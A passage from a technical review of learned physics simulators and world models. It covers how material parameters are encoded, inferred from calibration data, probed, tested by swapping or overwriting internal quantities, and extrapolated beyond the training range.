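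Manoharan, Iqbal and Kumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators*, looked for a cheaper way to cover many materials. They began with a simulator that had trained on only one, with a friction angle of 30°, and added a small network that adjusts its internal features. If h is a list of features inside the simulator, the adjusted features are

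h′ = γ ⊙ h + β

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The small network calculates the scales γ and shifts β from the material value and the current features, because a material's response also depends on the stress it is under.

Scaling and shifting are a sensible choice for granular material, which resists sliding up to a shear stress of σ tan φ + c, where σ is the pressure, φ is the friction angle, and c is the cohesion, or strength at zero pressure. Raising φ from 20° to 40° multiplies the pressure term by 2.3, while cohesion adds a constant. The simulator's features need not correspond to these terms, but scaling and shifting them can express both kinds of change.

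Manoharan and colleagues also investigated which parts of the simulator to adjust for a new material. When they retrained the whole simulator for a new friction angle, about 6% of the weights accounted for nearly 85% of the change. Retraining a single round of message passing worked almost as well as retraining all ten. They attribute this to material strength depending on the local stress at each point, so the early rounds, where nodes have information only about their neighbours, can represent it. Adjusting the first round was enough for friction, but cohesion required the first five, probably because the original simulator had been trained on a material whose strength came almost entirely from friction.

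| Property | Training values | New values inside the range | New values outside the range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction angle | 20°, 25°, 35°, 40° | 22.5°, 37.5° | 17.5°, 42.5° | Errors similar to those of simulators retrained for each angle |
| Cohesion (kPa) | 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 | 0.625, 1.125 | 0.375, 1.375 | Similar errors inside; larger errors outside |

Outside the range of cohesion, the errors were still almost ten times lower than those of the original simulator, but that simulator is a weak baseline because it ignores cohesion. The tests went only 2.5° and 0.125 kPa beyond the ranges, and each experiment varied only one of the two properties.

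The main benefit is the saving in data and computing time. Each new material needed only about the first 30% of 12 simulations, when the collapse speeds up and differences between materials are clearest. Training the original simulator took 193 hours, while adapting it to a range of materials took 2.65 hours. One simulation with the conventional solver took 104 minutes on 56 processor cores.

### Encoding observed motion into a material vector

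When a material's properties are unknown, the simulator can receive a context vector inferred from calibration data. *MaNGO* (Dahlinger, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does this for deformable objects represented as meshes of small triangles, whose corners are the nodes. Its calibration data are one to eight recorded deformations of the same material from different starting conditions. An encoder summarises each node's motion over time, averages these summaries over the nodes, and combines the recordings into one vector, which the simulator copies to every node.

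MaNGO also predicts the whole trajectory at once instead of step by step, so errors don't feed back into later inputs. It alternates message passing within each time step with a network that links the time steps. In the scene where a ball falls onto cloth, a conventional graph simulator had about ten times MaNGO's error when both were given the true parameters. However, MaNGO's memory use grows with the number of steps, and its edges stay fixed, which rules out materials such as flowing sand, where neighbours keep changing.

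On four simulated datasets, MaNGO performed nearly as well as a version given privileged access to the parameters, and two or three recordings were usually enough. Estimating the parameters explicitly and passing them to the simulator was competitive only on the easiest dataset. In the puck experiments of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, explicit estimates led to better planning than a learned vector.

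The encoder needs the path of every mesh node, which a camera cannot record directly. A depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of positions on visible surfaces, without matching the points in one frame to those in the next. *Point Cloud Sequence Encoding for Material-conditioned Graph Network Simulators* (Dahlinger, Gyenes and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PEACH, a system that treats time as a fourth coordinate and groups points that are close together in space and time. A transformer turns each recording's groups into one vector of 128 numbers, and PEACH merges the vectors from all recordings. MaNGO's simulator then makes the forecast from the merged vector and a mesh of the object's initial shape.

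PEACH trains only on simulated data. Besides forecasting, it has to predict the true physical parameters from its vector and reconstruct the object's surface. Accuracy dropped substantially without these two tasks, but restoring surface reconstruction alone recovered most of the loss, so training may not need parameter labels. In simulation, PEACH was more accurate than MaNGO on three of four scenes, even though MaNGO received the full meshes. Dahlinger and colleagues suggest that MaNGO did worse because its encoder is simpler.

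They also measured whether materials with similar parameters received similar vectors. The table gives the rank correlation between distances in parameter space and distances between vectors.

| Simulated scene | Hidden parameters that vary | Training materials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pressed by a disc | Poisson's ratio (sideways response to squeezing) | 600 | 0.97 |
| Sheet bent by two forces | Stiffness | 460 | 0.96 |
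| Beam bent by changing forces | Stiffness, Poisson's ratio, viscosity | 380 | 0.64 |
| Ball dropped on a trampoline | Five, including ball mass and sheet stiffness and thickness | 600 | 0.60 |

How far the trampoline stretches depends mainly on the ball's mass divided by the product of the sheet's stiffness and thickness, so a heavy ball on a stiff sheet can look much like a light ball on a soft one. A good encoder should give these two cases similar vectors, so the lower correlations don't necessarily mean that the encoder missed something. The sliding puck has the same kind of ambiguity between friction and gravity.

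In a test with real objects, a robot dropped balls weighing 21 to 269 g onto latex sheets 0.15 to 0.38 mm thick. PEACH had never trained on real recordings, but it predicted how far the sheets would stretch, while a simulator without calibration data predicted almost no stretching. PEACH was also more accurate than a simulator given material values, but this comparison is limited because the team could measure only some of those values and estimated the rest from published ones. All methods' errors grew after the bounce, because the ball's direction is hard to predict.

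Removing a quarter of the calibration points and adding an equal number of false ones barely changed PEACH's accuracy. In a version trained without artificially damaged data, the same changes made the forecast at maximum stretch nearly as poor as one made with no calibration.

Only the block scene tested parameters outside the training range, using Poisson's ratios from the extremes of the interval −0.9 to 0.49. PEACH stayed close to the simulator given the true value. But both use the same kind of learned simulator, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the inference held up outside the training range than that the forecasts were right.

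### Running the simulator backwards

A conditioned simulator can also estimate a material without an encoder. The program keeps the weights fixed, backpropagates the forecast error through the simulator, and adjusts the material value until the forecast matches the recording. CoDA fits its context vector the same way.

Suppose the simulator has learned the correct law for the collision, v = 2/(1 + m), where v is the speed of a puck of unknown mass m after a 1 kg puck hits it at 1 m/s. The recorded speed is 0.67 m/s. A first guess of m = 1 kg predicts 1 m/s, and the gradient of the squared error is −0.33, so a larger mass would fit better. With a step size of 1, the next guess is 1.33 kg, then 1.47 kg, and further steps approach 2 kg.

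Calculating the gradient of a long rollout takes a lot of memory if the program stores every intermediate result, so Choi and Kumar stored only some and recomputed the others. Their method converged orders of magnitude faster than estimating gradients by rerunning the simulator with slightly different values. Choi, Macedo and Liu (2025) extended the approach to layered slopes with both friction and cohesion in *Differentiable graph neural network simulator for forward and inverse modeling*.

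*Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (Choi and Macedo, 2026) uses such a simulator to estimate how much strength soil retained after it liquefied in two real dam failures, Lower San Fernando and La Marquesa. Only the shapes before and after each failure were on record, so Choi and Macedo searched, within limits set by prior knowledge, for the strength that reproduced the final distance the soil travelled. Their estimates agreed closely with published ones, but those were also inferred from failures, so the agreement supports the method without confirming the true strength. A single travel distance can determine only one unknown, just as one slide determines only the product μg.

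Fitting a learned simulator has practical advantages over fitting a physics engine, since conventional solvers for soil can take hours or days per run and usually provide no gradients. But errors in the learned simulator also bias the estimate. If the simulator in the collision example predicted speeds 5% too low, the search would settle on 1.85 kg instead of 2 kg, because the wrong mass cancels the error. A misspecified physics engine biases estimates in the same way, but its equations keep the same form at every parameter value, whereas a network's output can be arbitrary for values far from its training data. This is a good reason to limit the search to values near that data.

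Inaccurate material values can be useful for forecasting. Dahlinger and colleagues compared PEACH with a gradient search through a simulator that takes material values as input. Both methods forecast the bending beam better than the same kind of simulator given the true values, and the search had the lowest error. The researchers attribute this to both methods finding an effective stiffness that compensated for the simulator's errors. The search also matched the true-value simulator on the bent sheet and was about as accurate as PEACH on the simulated trampoline.

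For the pressed block, however, the search was much less accurate than PEACH. It found no meaningful value until the team added a penalty for predicted surfaces with no observed points nearby. It also got worse on the noisy trampoline recordings, and it took 82 seconds per material, about 140 times as long as PEACH.

Manoharan and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a black-box search, to estimate a single unknown, cohesion. After nine trials the estimate was 1.117 kPa, compared with a true value of 1.125 kPa. This was a favourable case because the target came from the same solver as the training data.

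### Ropes, grains, cloth and dough

*AdaptiGraph* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of search on real objects. Its simulator represents an object as particles, and each particle's features include its last three positions, its type of material and one continuous property, which is stiffness for ropes and cloth, grain size for piles, and the centre of pressure for boxes. Training used 1,000 simulated episodes for each type of material. With a new object, the robot chooses the pushes or pulls it predicts will move the object the most. After each one, a gradient-free search finds the property value that best fits all the motion so far.

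The benefit of adapting depended heavily on the object. Compared with the same model using an average property value, adapting cut forecast error by 90.8% for boxes but only 7.9% for ropes, 4.0% for cloth and 9.0% for grains. The centre of pressure determines which way a box turns, whereas a cloth's stiffness may matter little when a robot drags it a short way. The adapted model's error was also 5% to 10% lower than the fitted physics simulator's, and the search took 7 seconds instead of 900.

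For boxes, Zhang and colleagues placed weights at eight known positions, and all eight estimates were close to the true values. For the other objects, they could check only whether the order was right. The estimated stiffnesses put nine ropes in the same order a person would, and the estimated grain sizes put granola at the small end and toy blocks at the large end. Stiffness ran from 0 to 1 in training, and the search could go 20% beyond either end. The estimate was 1.09 for one very stiff rope and −0.05 for a very soft one. A negative stiffness has no physical meaning, but the estimated stiffness is a setting of the learned simulator, like the effective stiffness of the beam, and it still ranks the ropes correctly.

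An extra experiment let both stiffness and friction vary, and tested three ropes with and without a rubber sheet underneath. The model estimated higher friction on the rubber and similar stiffness on both surfaces. Its forecasts were generally better than those of the model with stiffness alone.

Training on real recordings avoids the gap between simulated and real materials. *Learned Differentiable Physics for Planning with and Designing Deformable-manipulation Tools* (Cugito and Allen, 2026) trains a graph network on depth-camera recordings of a robot shaping dough with nine tools. The network was more accurate than a material point simulator fitted to the same data. This approach requires recordings of the actual material, which AdaptiGraph's simulated training was meant to avoid.

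*PhysReal* (2026) objects that models such as AdaptiGraph represent a material's response with learned weights instead of an explicit law relating stress to deformation, which can make them less reliable in interactions unlike those in training. A hybrid model is one answer. *Learning Equivariant Neural-Augmented Object Dynamics from Few Interactions* (Orozco, Kusnur and colleagues, 2026) found that graph networks alone did not keep motion physically possible over long forecasts and could need a lot of data. The paper represented ropes, cloth, stuffed animals and rigid objects as particles joined by springs, and used a graph network to guide the spring model. This hybrid learned from limited real data and outperformed earlier methods in forecasting and robot planning.

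## Whether a model that encodes a parameter also uses it

PEACH gave similar vectors to materials of similar stiffness, and the vectors that Luo and colleagues computed from calibration clips corresponded to the position of a block's centre of mass. Both models therefore encode information about a parameter. But a network could encode a puck's friction correctly in one layer and still forecast the same 0.38 m slide for every puck, so whether a model's forecasts depend on the parameter has to be measured separately.

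### What a probe measures

Researchers usually measure what a model encodes with a linear probe, a small regression that they fit after training ends. They freeze the model, run it on many episodes whose friction they know, and record its internal state h, a list of perhaps 200 numbers, each time. They then find the weights w and offset b that bring w·h + b closest to the true friction, and test this formula on other episodes. The usual score is

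R² = 1 − Σ(θ − θ̂)² / Σ(θ − θ̄)²

where θ is the true value in each test episode, θ̂ is the probe's estimate and θ̄ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose half the pucks have μ = 0.1 and half have μ = 0.2, and the probe estimates 0.12 and 0.18. Each error is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for guessing the average, so R² = 1 − 0.0004/0.0025 = 0.84. The readout of a parameter is how well such a probe recovers it.

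A probe can score highly even if the model doesn't use the parameter. If the internal state consists of position, speed and friction, but the next layer multiplies the friction by zero, the probe scores 1 and friction has no effect on the forecasts. A model can also use a parameter that a linear probe misses. For example, a state could store a puck's deviation from average friction as the product of two numbers whose signs flip together at random. A linear probe would then score 0, but a predictor that multiplies the two numbers would recover the exact friction.

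This problem came up earlier in research on language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests in which a probe accurately extracted a property that the task did not need. A flexible probe can also memorise patterns, so its score partly reflects the probe itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) therefore reviews baselines and control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the model's internal state and measures the effect on the model's main task.

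In world models too, a probe can recover a quantity accurately even when the model forecasts poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, planned the motion of a cart and pole with the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the reward fell. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, trained a latent world model to also output objects' poses. This raised the R² for object position from 0.978 to 0.991, but rollout error and success at robot tasks stayed about the same. Both experiments concern positions and velocities, which a model can infer from a few frames. Hidden parameters have weaker effects on the observations, so a probe may fail to recover them only because the sensors never captured those effects.

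### A reference for what the sensors reveal

Tan and colleagues designed PokeWorld to separate these possibilities. Its objects look identical but differ in mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k. An object's velocity v follows

m dv/dt = k d^{3/2} n − γmv + (force from walls)

where d is how far the finger presses into the object and n is the direction of contact. Each parameter affects a different part of the motion. Drag sets how quickly a gliding object slows, with speed falling as e^{−γt} whatever the mass. An object released at 1 unit per second travels 0.66 units in 0.8 s at the lowest drag (0.5) and 0.24 at the highest (4). Mass determines how much a given push changes the object's speed. Stiffness determines how high and how brief the force peak is on impact, and barely changes where the object goes.

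Tan and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to estimate the parameters directly from 16 steps of raw sensor data, and they use its R² as a reference for how well the parameters can be recovered. If the reference is high and a world model's readout is low, the information was in the data but the probe didn't find it in the model. This is a practical way to check identifiability, but the reference is only what one network achieved, so it isn't an upper limit. When they trained a world model on the true parameter values, its drag readout reached an R² of 0.46, above the reference of 0.41.

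The world models encode each step as a vector, summarise the history with a transformer, and predict the vectors 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Tan and colleagues varied which sensors each model received and which it also had to predict. The sensors were a camera, the finger's position and speed, and touch. The table gives the readout from windows that include contact.

| Sensors received | Sensors predicted besides future vectors | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
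|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Camera, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Recovery reference, all sensors* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness could be read from a model that received the full touch signal only if the model also had to predict touch. A model that predicted touch without receiving it had a stiffness readout of 0.43, because the actions and images contain some evidence of how hard the finger hits.

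### Why training keeps some parameters and not others

Tan and colleagues explain this result through the squared-error loss, which, as with the two pucks, is lowest when the model forecasts the average of the outcomes it cannot distinguish. Encoding a parameter reduces the loss only if the parameter shifts that average. A puck's friction shifts it a great deal. But a stiff object and a soft one follow almost the same path after a push, so stiffness barely changes the best forecast of future images, although it does change the best forecast of the force peak.

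To test this explanation, they varied the weight of contact steps in the touch loss. At weights of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout was 0.49, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. Each setting had one training run, but the steady decline is strong evidence that the force peak makes the model encode stiffness.

Forecast length matters for the same reason. Velocity barely changes the next frame but clearly changes the one sixteen steps later. In one comparison of camera-only models, the velocity readout was 0.30 when the model predicted only the next step and 0.64 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. Giving the next-step prediction alone the same total weight in the loss raised the readout only to 0.39.

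The argument accounts for what training rewards, but a network could still retain an unrewarded quantity by accident. Tan and colleagues' experiment on RH20T, a set of real-robot recordings, suggests that training can make such a quantity harder to recover. They gave a network the camera image, the arm's pose and the force measured at its wrist. Before training, a probe recovered the current force with an R² of 0.91 on unfamiliar tasks. After training to predict only future vectors, the score was −0.16, and after training to predict pose and force as well, it was 0.88. Training a network to predict force without giving it force as input did not help on these recordings (−0.21), although it did in PokeWorld. RH20T also does not record masses or stiffnesses, so the experiment tests a quantity the sensors measure directly, not a hidden parameter.

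### How far forecasts depend on a parameter

Forecast dependence needs a different measurement. Tan and colleagues regress the model's forecast, such as how far an object glides, on the parameter, while controlling for the starting state and the other parameters. They do the same with the simulator's true outcome, then divide one slope by the other:

S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

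If each extra unit of drag shortens the real glide by 0.10 and the forecast glide by 0.05, S is 0.5. A value of 1 means the forecast changes with drag at the right rate, 0 means it does not change with drag, and a negative value means it changes in the wrong direction. A model can score 1 and still be wrong by a constant amount, because S compares only the slopes.

The model that received and predicted all the sensors had a drag readout of 0.12, but its forecast glides shortened with drag at nearly the true rate (S = 1.04). The glides were somewhat too short overall. The readout was low partly because it was measured on windows with contact, which rarely include a free glide. On pure glides the probe did much better but still fell well short of the reference of 0.99. The forecasts therefore used drag information that a linear probe could only partly extract.

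The opposite mismatch, where a model encodes a parameter but doesn't use it correctly, is more worrying. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets that make each parameter easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which equals −4γΔt. A probe then recovered drag almost perfectly from glides, but the model's forecast glides got longer as drag increased, when they should have got shorter. The extra targets have their own output layers, so a model can learn to predict them even if the layer that makes the forecasts doesn't use the same information.

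This model was compared with a baseline and with a model given the true parameters. The mass test was a push against a resting object, the drag test was the release of a moving object, and the stiffness test was an impact.

| Parameter | Readout, baseline | Readout, extra targets | S, baseline | S, extra targets | S, true parameters given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
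| Drag | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read from the model, but changed the forecasts far less. Even with the true values as input, the forecasts responded to mass and drag only about half as strongly as they should have, so missing information cannot fully explain the weak response.

To look for another cause, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained new output layers to forecast the outcome of a 16-step push. Some predicted the future latent state, as before, and others predicted how much further the object moves with the push than without it. For the model with extra targets, the squared error in the push's effect, as a share of the effect itself, was 0.34 with the usual objective and 0.19 with the new one. Supplying the true parameters under the usual objective reduced the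 error only to 0.33. Tan and colleagues conclude that the objective limits accuracy more than the encoded information does.

That conclusion holds for average error, but less well for dependence on mass. The baseline model's error also fell to 0.19 with the new objective, but its S for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the model with extra targets. The baseline had evidently learned the typical effect of a push, but not that heavy objects move less. The model's predictions depended correctly on mass only when it had both readable information about mass and a suitable objective.

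Other work supports training on the effects of actions. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) ran a simulator from the same saved state under two different actions and trained models to predict the difference between the outcomes. This reduced error in the predicted effect by about 20% on benchmarks with shifted physics. Training from scratch this way made ordinary forecasts less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

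PokeWorld is a small two-dimensional test with three hidden parameters and models of about five million weights. The models in the table above received each object's position and velocity directly, and the extra targets came from the simulator's internal state, which a real robot would not have. Larger models trained on video might encode more physics without such help.

### Replacing the context with another system's

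Another way to test whether a model uses a parameter is to give it context from a system where that parameter differs. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* does this with two balls joined by a spring. It replaces the context vector with one from a system of different mass, drag or stiffness, and keeps the initial state, the actions and the network's weights fixed. For all three parameters, the forecasts then fit a simulation with the new system's physics better than one with other physics. The forecasts came from a separate predictor fitted to the frozen vectors, so the result shows that a predictor can use the context, but not that the original predictor does.

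The context improved forecasts by 2.0% one step ahead and 35.7% sixteen steps ahead, which is consistent with the argument about squared error. On PokeWorld, however, predictors with the context had higher error than those without it in all five runs. A model can depend on a parameter without benefiting from it if it uses the parameter inaccurately.

Training can also make one property easier to read out and another harder. The method pairs recordings that share certain properties and pulls their vectors together. When PokeWorld pairs shared only mass, the readout was 0.53 for mass and 0.31 for drag. When they shared both mass and drag, the readout rose to 0.93 for drag but fell to 0.07 for mass.

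### CALIPER: two strikes, then a forecast

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) is a benchmark centred on swapped evidence. It tests pretrained visual encoders, the networks that turn images into vectors for a world model. In each simulated episode, a standard puck strikes a box of unknown mass and friction at 0.45 m/s and again at 0.75 m/s, and the encoder receives full clips of both strikes for calibration. A third clip shows a strike at a new speed but stops at the moment of contact. A linear regression then uses the encoder's vectors and the strike speed to predict how far the box will slide. The box's appearance is unrelated to its physics, so only the calibration clips can reveal how it responds.

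A simple calculation shows why those clips are enough. In an idealised head-on collision, the box leaves at a speed proportional to the puck's speed u, then slides a distance proportional to the square of its own speed. The distance is Cu², where C combines the masses and the friction. If a 0.45 m/s strike moves the box 4 cm, a 0.75 m/s strike moves it 4 × (0.75/0.45)², or about 11 cm. The forecast depends only on C, which can be the same for a heavy, slippery box and a light, rough one.

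Mehta and Baviskar tested eight representations on 2,000 episodes. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE learned by predicting missing parts of videos, while VC-1, R3M and DINOv2 process each frame separately. The other three were raw pixels, differences between frames, and an image network with random weights. They ran the test in a clean scene with a fixed camera and in a varied scene where the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two distracting objects changed with every clip.

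| Representation | R², clean scene | R², varied scene | R², varied scene, swapped clips | Median miss when aiming, varied scene (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.470 | 4.0 |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 0.473 | 5.7 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 0.474 | 7.1 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 0.477 | 8.5 |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 0.470 | 13.2 |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 0.472 | 12.7 |
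| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 0.476 | 13.5 |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 19.6 |

Strike speed alone gives an R² of about 0.52. Swapping in another box's clips returned every representation to about that level in both scenes, so the forecasts relied on the box's own clips. But in the clean scene the swap test could not distinguish a good encoder from an untrained one, because all eight scores were within 0.02 of each other. With a fixed camera, a 5 cm slide always covers the same number of pixels, and almost any transformation of the image preserves that displacement. In the varied scene the camera could also change the image, and the scores spread over a range of 0.50.

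The last column comes from a simple control task in which the regression sets the strike speed to send the box a given distance and the simulator carries out the strike. The untrained network did no better than ignoring the box's physics, which gives a median miss of 19.0 mm.

### Why probes could not rank the encoders

Mehta and Baviskar also probed the vectors for mass and friction. The friction probe on the untrained network's vectors had an R² of 0.361 when they averaged the vectors over the frames of a clip, and 0.672 when they joined them end to end. The second figure is higher than VC-1's (0.633), but the slide predictions didn't change. The probe scores depended more on this processing choice than on whether the encoder had been trained.

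Mehta and Baviskar applied the erasure test from *Amnesic Probing*, removing the directions in the vectors from which a probe could recover mass. In the clean scene, this lowered the R² for raw pixels by only 0.001, although a probe had recovered mass almost perfectly (0.983). In the varied scene, it lowered the R² by 0.350. They attribute the difference to redundancy. Raw pixels record the box's position in every frame, so with a fixed camera the forecast can recover the slide distance from what remains. An erasure result therefore applies only to the model and scene tested, and a small effect doesn't prove that the information was useless.

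Because of these failures, Mehta and Baviskar recommend that benchmark researchers simulate each physical change before running any model and publish how much it moves the outcome. When they did this for their own earlier benchmark, the outcome barely moved in 13 of 20 combinations of task and property. In some tasks the object just fell, which doesn't depend on mass or friction. The simulator had also replaced the setting meant to make objects rigid with its default, giving only a warning, so the rigid and soft versions of each scene were identical. Mehta and Baviskar also recommend reporting the scores of random features and raw pixels beside the best model's, because a gap of a few hundredths means that the scene, not the encoder, determines the score. They say any claim that a model uses a property needs a swap or erasure test.

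Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that a parameter can strongly affect the motion and still be unnecessary for a forecast, if the current state already reveals it. In one of their simulations, a hidden attractor in one of four corners pulls on a moving point. Knowing the corner would improve the next-step prediction by about 1 nat if the state gave no clue to it. In the states the point visited, the gain was only 0.11 nats, because the point's velocity already showed which way the attractor was pulling. Resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised the gain to 0.47 nats. A benchmark with random starting speeds and short episodes can therefore be a much better test of inference than one with a wider range of parameters. The paper's figures cover only one-step predictions under random actions, so the hidden corner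 could matter more in long rollouts.

CALIPER covers only simulated clips of rigid boxes, with one collision per clip. It also tests encoders with a regression fitted afterwards, not with a world model's own rollouts, so an encoder's ranking could change if its own predictor made the forecasts. The clip swap in *IMPLY*, described earlier, applies the same test to a full world model.

### Overwriting a quantity inside the network

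The swap tests change a model's input, but Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, change one quantity inside the network and leave everything else alone. They trained a network to predict the next angle and speed of a frictionless pendulum from the current ones. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy, which stays constant as it swings, with an R² of 1.00.

The probe's weights define a direction û in the internal state h. Liao and Cao take the internal state h′ from a second pendulum with a different energy and replace only the component along that direction:

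h_new = h + û(û·h′ − û·h)

When the rest of the network is then run, the change in its output has a correlation of −0.01 with the difference in energy, so the next-state prediction does not use the energy direction. This is reasonable, because the current angle and speed already determine the next ones.

Liao and Cao next trained a small output layer on the same frozen internal states to predict the highest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends only on its energy. The same replacement changed this layer's output as it should, with a correlation of 0.97. They call the difference between the two correlations, 0.98 here, the deployment gap. It measures how much more an energy-related output depends on the direction than the model's ordinary forecast does.

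The experiment shows that a quantity can have a perfect probe score and still have no effect on the forecast. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that the training objective determines what a model uses, because the pendulum network itself never changed, and a new layer trained to output something equivalent to energy will naturally depend on energy. The wave simulation is more direct evidence. A network trained to predict the next state had an energy readout of only 0.13, compared with 0.99 for one trained to predict energy.

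Total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network outputs, so changing the momentum direction changes the output automatically. Liao and Cao set aside this and similar conserved quantities as confounded. They also report conflicting correlations for one of these quantities, −0.69 in one place and −1.02 in another, and the second is impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1.

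### The deployment gap and failure outside training

To see how the gap relates to generalisation, Liao and Cao trained twelve models on a task with a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in training but not in the test. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve. Six had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 once the shortcut stopped working, while the other six had a gap of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. The correlation between gap and accuracy across the models was 0.97.

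This correlation is less precise than it looks because the models form two tight groups, and any measure that separates two such groups will correlate strongly with accuracy. The result shows that the gap can identify models that rely on a shortcut, but not that it can predict how gradually a model's forecasts worsen as gravity or friction moves beyond the training range.

The pendulum result extends to Poseidon-B, a larger pretrained network with 158 million parameters that forecasts fluid flow and similar systems. A probe recovered the flow's kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. Replacing the energy direction had almost no effect on the forecast (a correlation of 0.06) but a strong effect on a new output layer trained to predict energy (0.85). This test has the same weakness as the pendulum test, because the 0.85 comes from the new layer.

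A network that receives a pendulum's angle and speed can forecast its motion without using its energy, so a model that encodes energy may lose no accuracy by not using it. Hidden friction is different because it can't be computed from a puck's position and speed at one moment. A model that encodes friction but doesn't use it therefore loses accuracy.

Replacing a single direction can also miss information that the network stores in several places. In Liao and Cao's pendulum networks trained to output energy, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.19 as the hidden layer grew from 16 to 64 units, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. For next-state prediction, they replaced up to 16 directions at once and still found no effect, so redundancy probably does not explain that result. Redundancy is a bigger concern in large video models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido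 and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 spread an object's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, and that changing it required adjusting dozens of them together. Comparing whole forecasts with known changes in a simulator, as Gu and Yan do with their twin mechanisms, does not require finding where a network stores the parameter.

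## Predicting at parameter values never seen in training

A model's forecasts can change with friction at the right rate throughout the training range and still be wrong beyond it. Within the range, training on recorded motion corrects errors in how the forecasts depend on friction. Outside it there are no recordings, so the forecasts depend on how the network extrapolates or on what its designers built in.

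### Why more data from inside the range does not help

Suppose a model is trained on sliding pucks with friction coefficients μ between 0.1 and 0.2, which decelerate at 9.8μ m/s². It could learn a rule that gives 9.8μ up to μ = 0.2 and 1.96 m/s² for any higher μ. This rule and the true one agree on every training slide, and more slides from the same range would not distinguish them. But a puck with μ = 0.3, launched at 1 m/s, slides 0.17 m, while the learned rule predicts 0.26 m.

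Requiring the model to be smooth, with no corner at 0.2, does not solve the problem. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Semigroup-JEPA* that for any smooth model, another smooth model matches it at every gravity in a finite training set and differs from it by any chosen amount at a new one. They construct the second model by adding a polynomial that is zero at all the training gravities. Wang, Priye and colleagues make the same argument for dynamics in general in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*. Something other than the data therefore has to restrict how the parameter enters the model. This can be an equation supplied by the designer or the network's tendency to learn fairly simple functions. The latter guarantees nothing but may work in practice.

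*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trains transformers on simple recurrences such as the logistic map, x_{t+1} = r·x_t(1 − x_t), without examples of chaotic motion, and then tests their forecasts at new values of r. The learned maps kept the overall organisation of the true family, but not its formula. For a fixed x, the true map is a straight line in r, whereas the learned one curved, and its slope in r was off by roughly a fifth. Three training runs with different random seeds also shifted the same series of landmarks along r, one by as much as 0.060 downwards and another by as much as 0.036 upwards, so the training data did not determine the landmarks' positions.

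### Training on a narrow band of gravities

Liu and colleagues studied extrapolation to new values of gravity. Their model receives gravity as a number, so it doesn't have to infer it. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder turns each camera image into 256 numbers, and a predictor uses the last 20 frames, the actions and the gravity to predict the next 256 numbers.

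Most such models train one step ahead, always starting from real encoded frames. This one feeds its own predictions back in for five steps during training and minimises

Σ_k w_k ‖ẑ_{t+k} − z_{t+k}‖², for k = 1 to 5

where ẑ is the predicted latent state, z is the encoded real frame, and each weight w_k is 0.95 times the one before. (An extra term keeps the latent states spread out, since otherwise the encoder could reach zero error by giving every image the same vector.)

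As in PokeWorld, predicting further ahead makes training more sensitive to velocity, because the effect of a wrong speed grows with every frame.

The training data came from MuJoCo, with 8,000 episodes per task and gravities close to either 4 or 9.8 m/s². The tests used far wider grids of gravity values, including negative (upward) gravity and the gravities of Pluto, the Moon, Mars and Venus. The main comparison was with DINO-WM, which trains its predictor to predict one step ahead and for this comparison was also given the gravity value.

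| Task | Training gravity, m/s² (mean ± standard deviation) | Test gravities, m/s² | Measure | DINO-WM | Semigroup-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in flight | 9.8 ± 2 | 0 to 20 | Position error after 2.75 s | 11.5 cm | 7.6 cm |
| Ball in flight | 9.8 ± 2 | 0 to 20 | Velocity error after 2.75 s | 0.74 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| Square colliding inside a box | 4 ± 0.5 | −2 to 10 | Position error after 2.75 s | 2.01 m | 1.03 m |
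| Triangle colliding inside a box | 4 ± 0.5 | −2 to 10 | Position error after 2.75 s | 2.76 m | 2.53 m |
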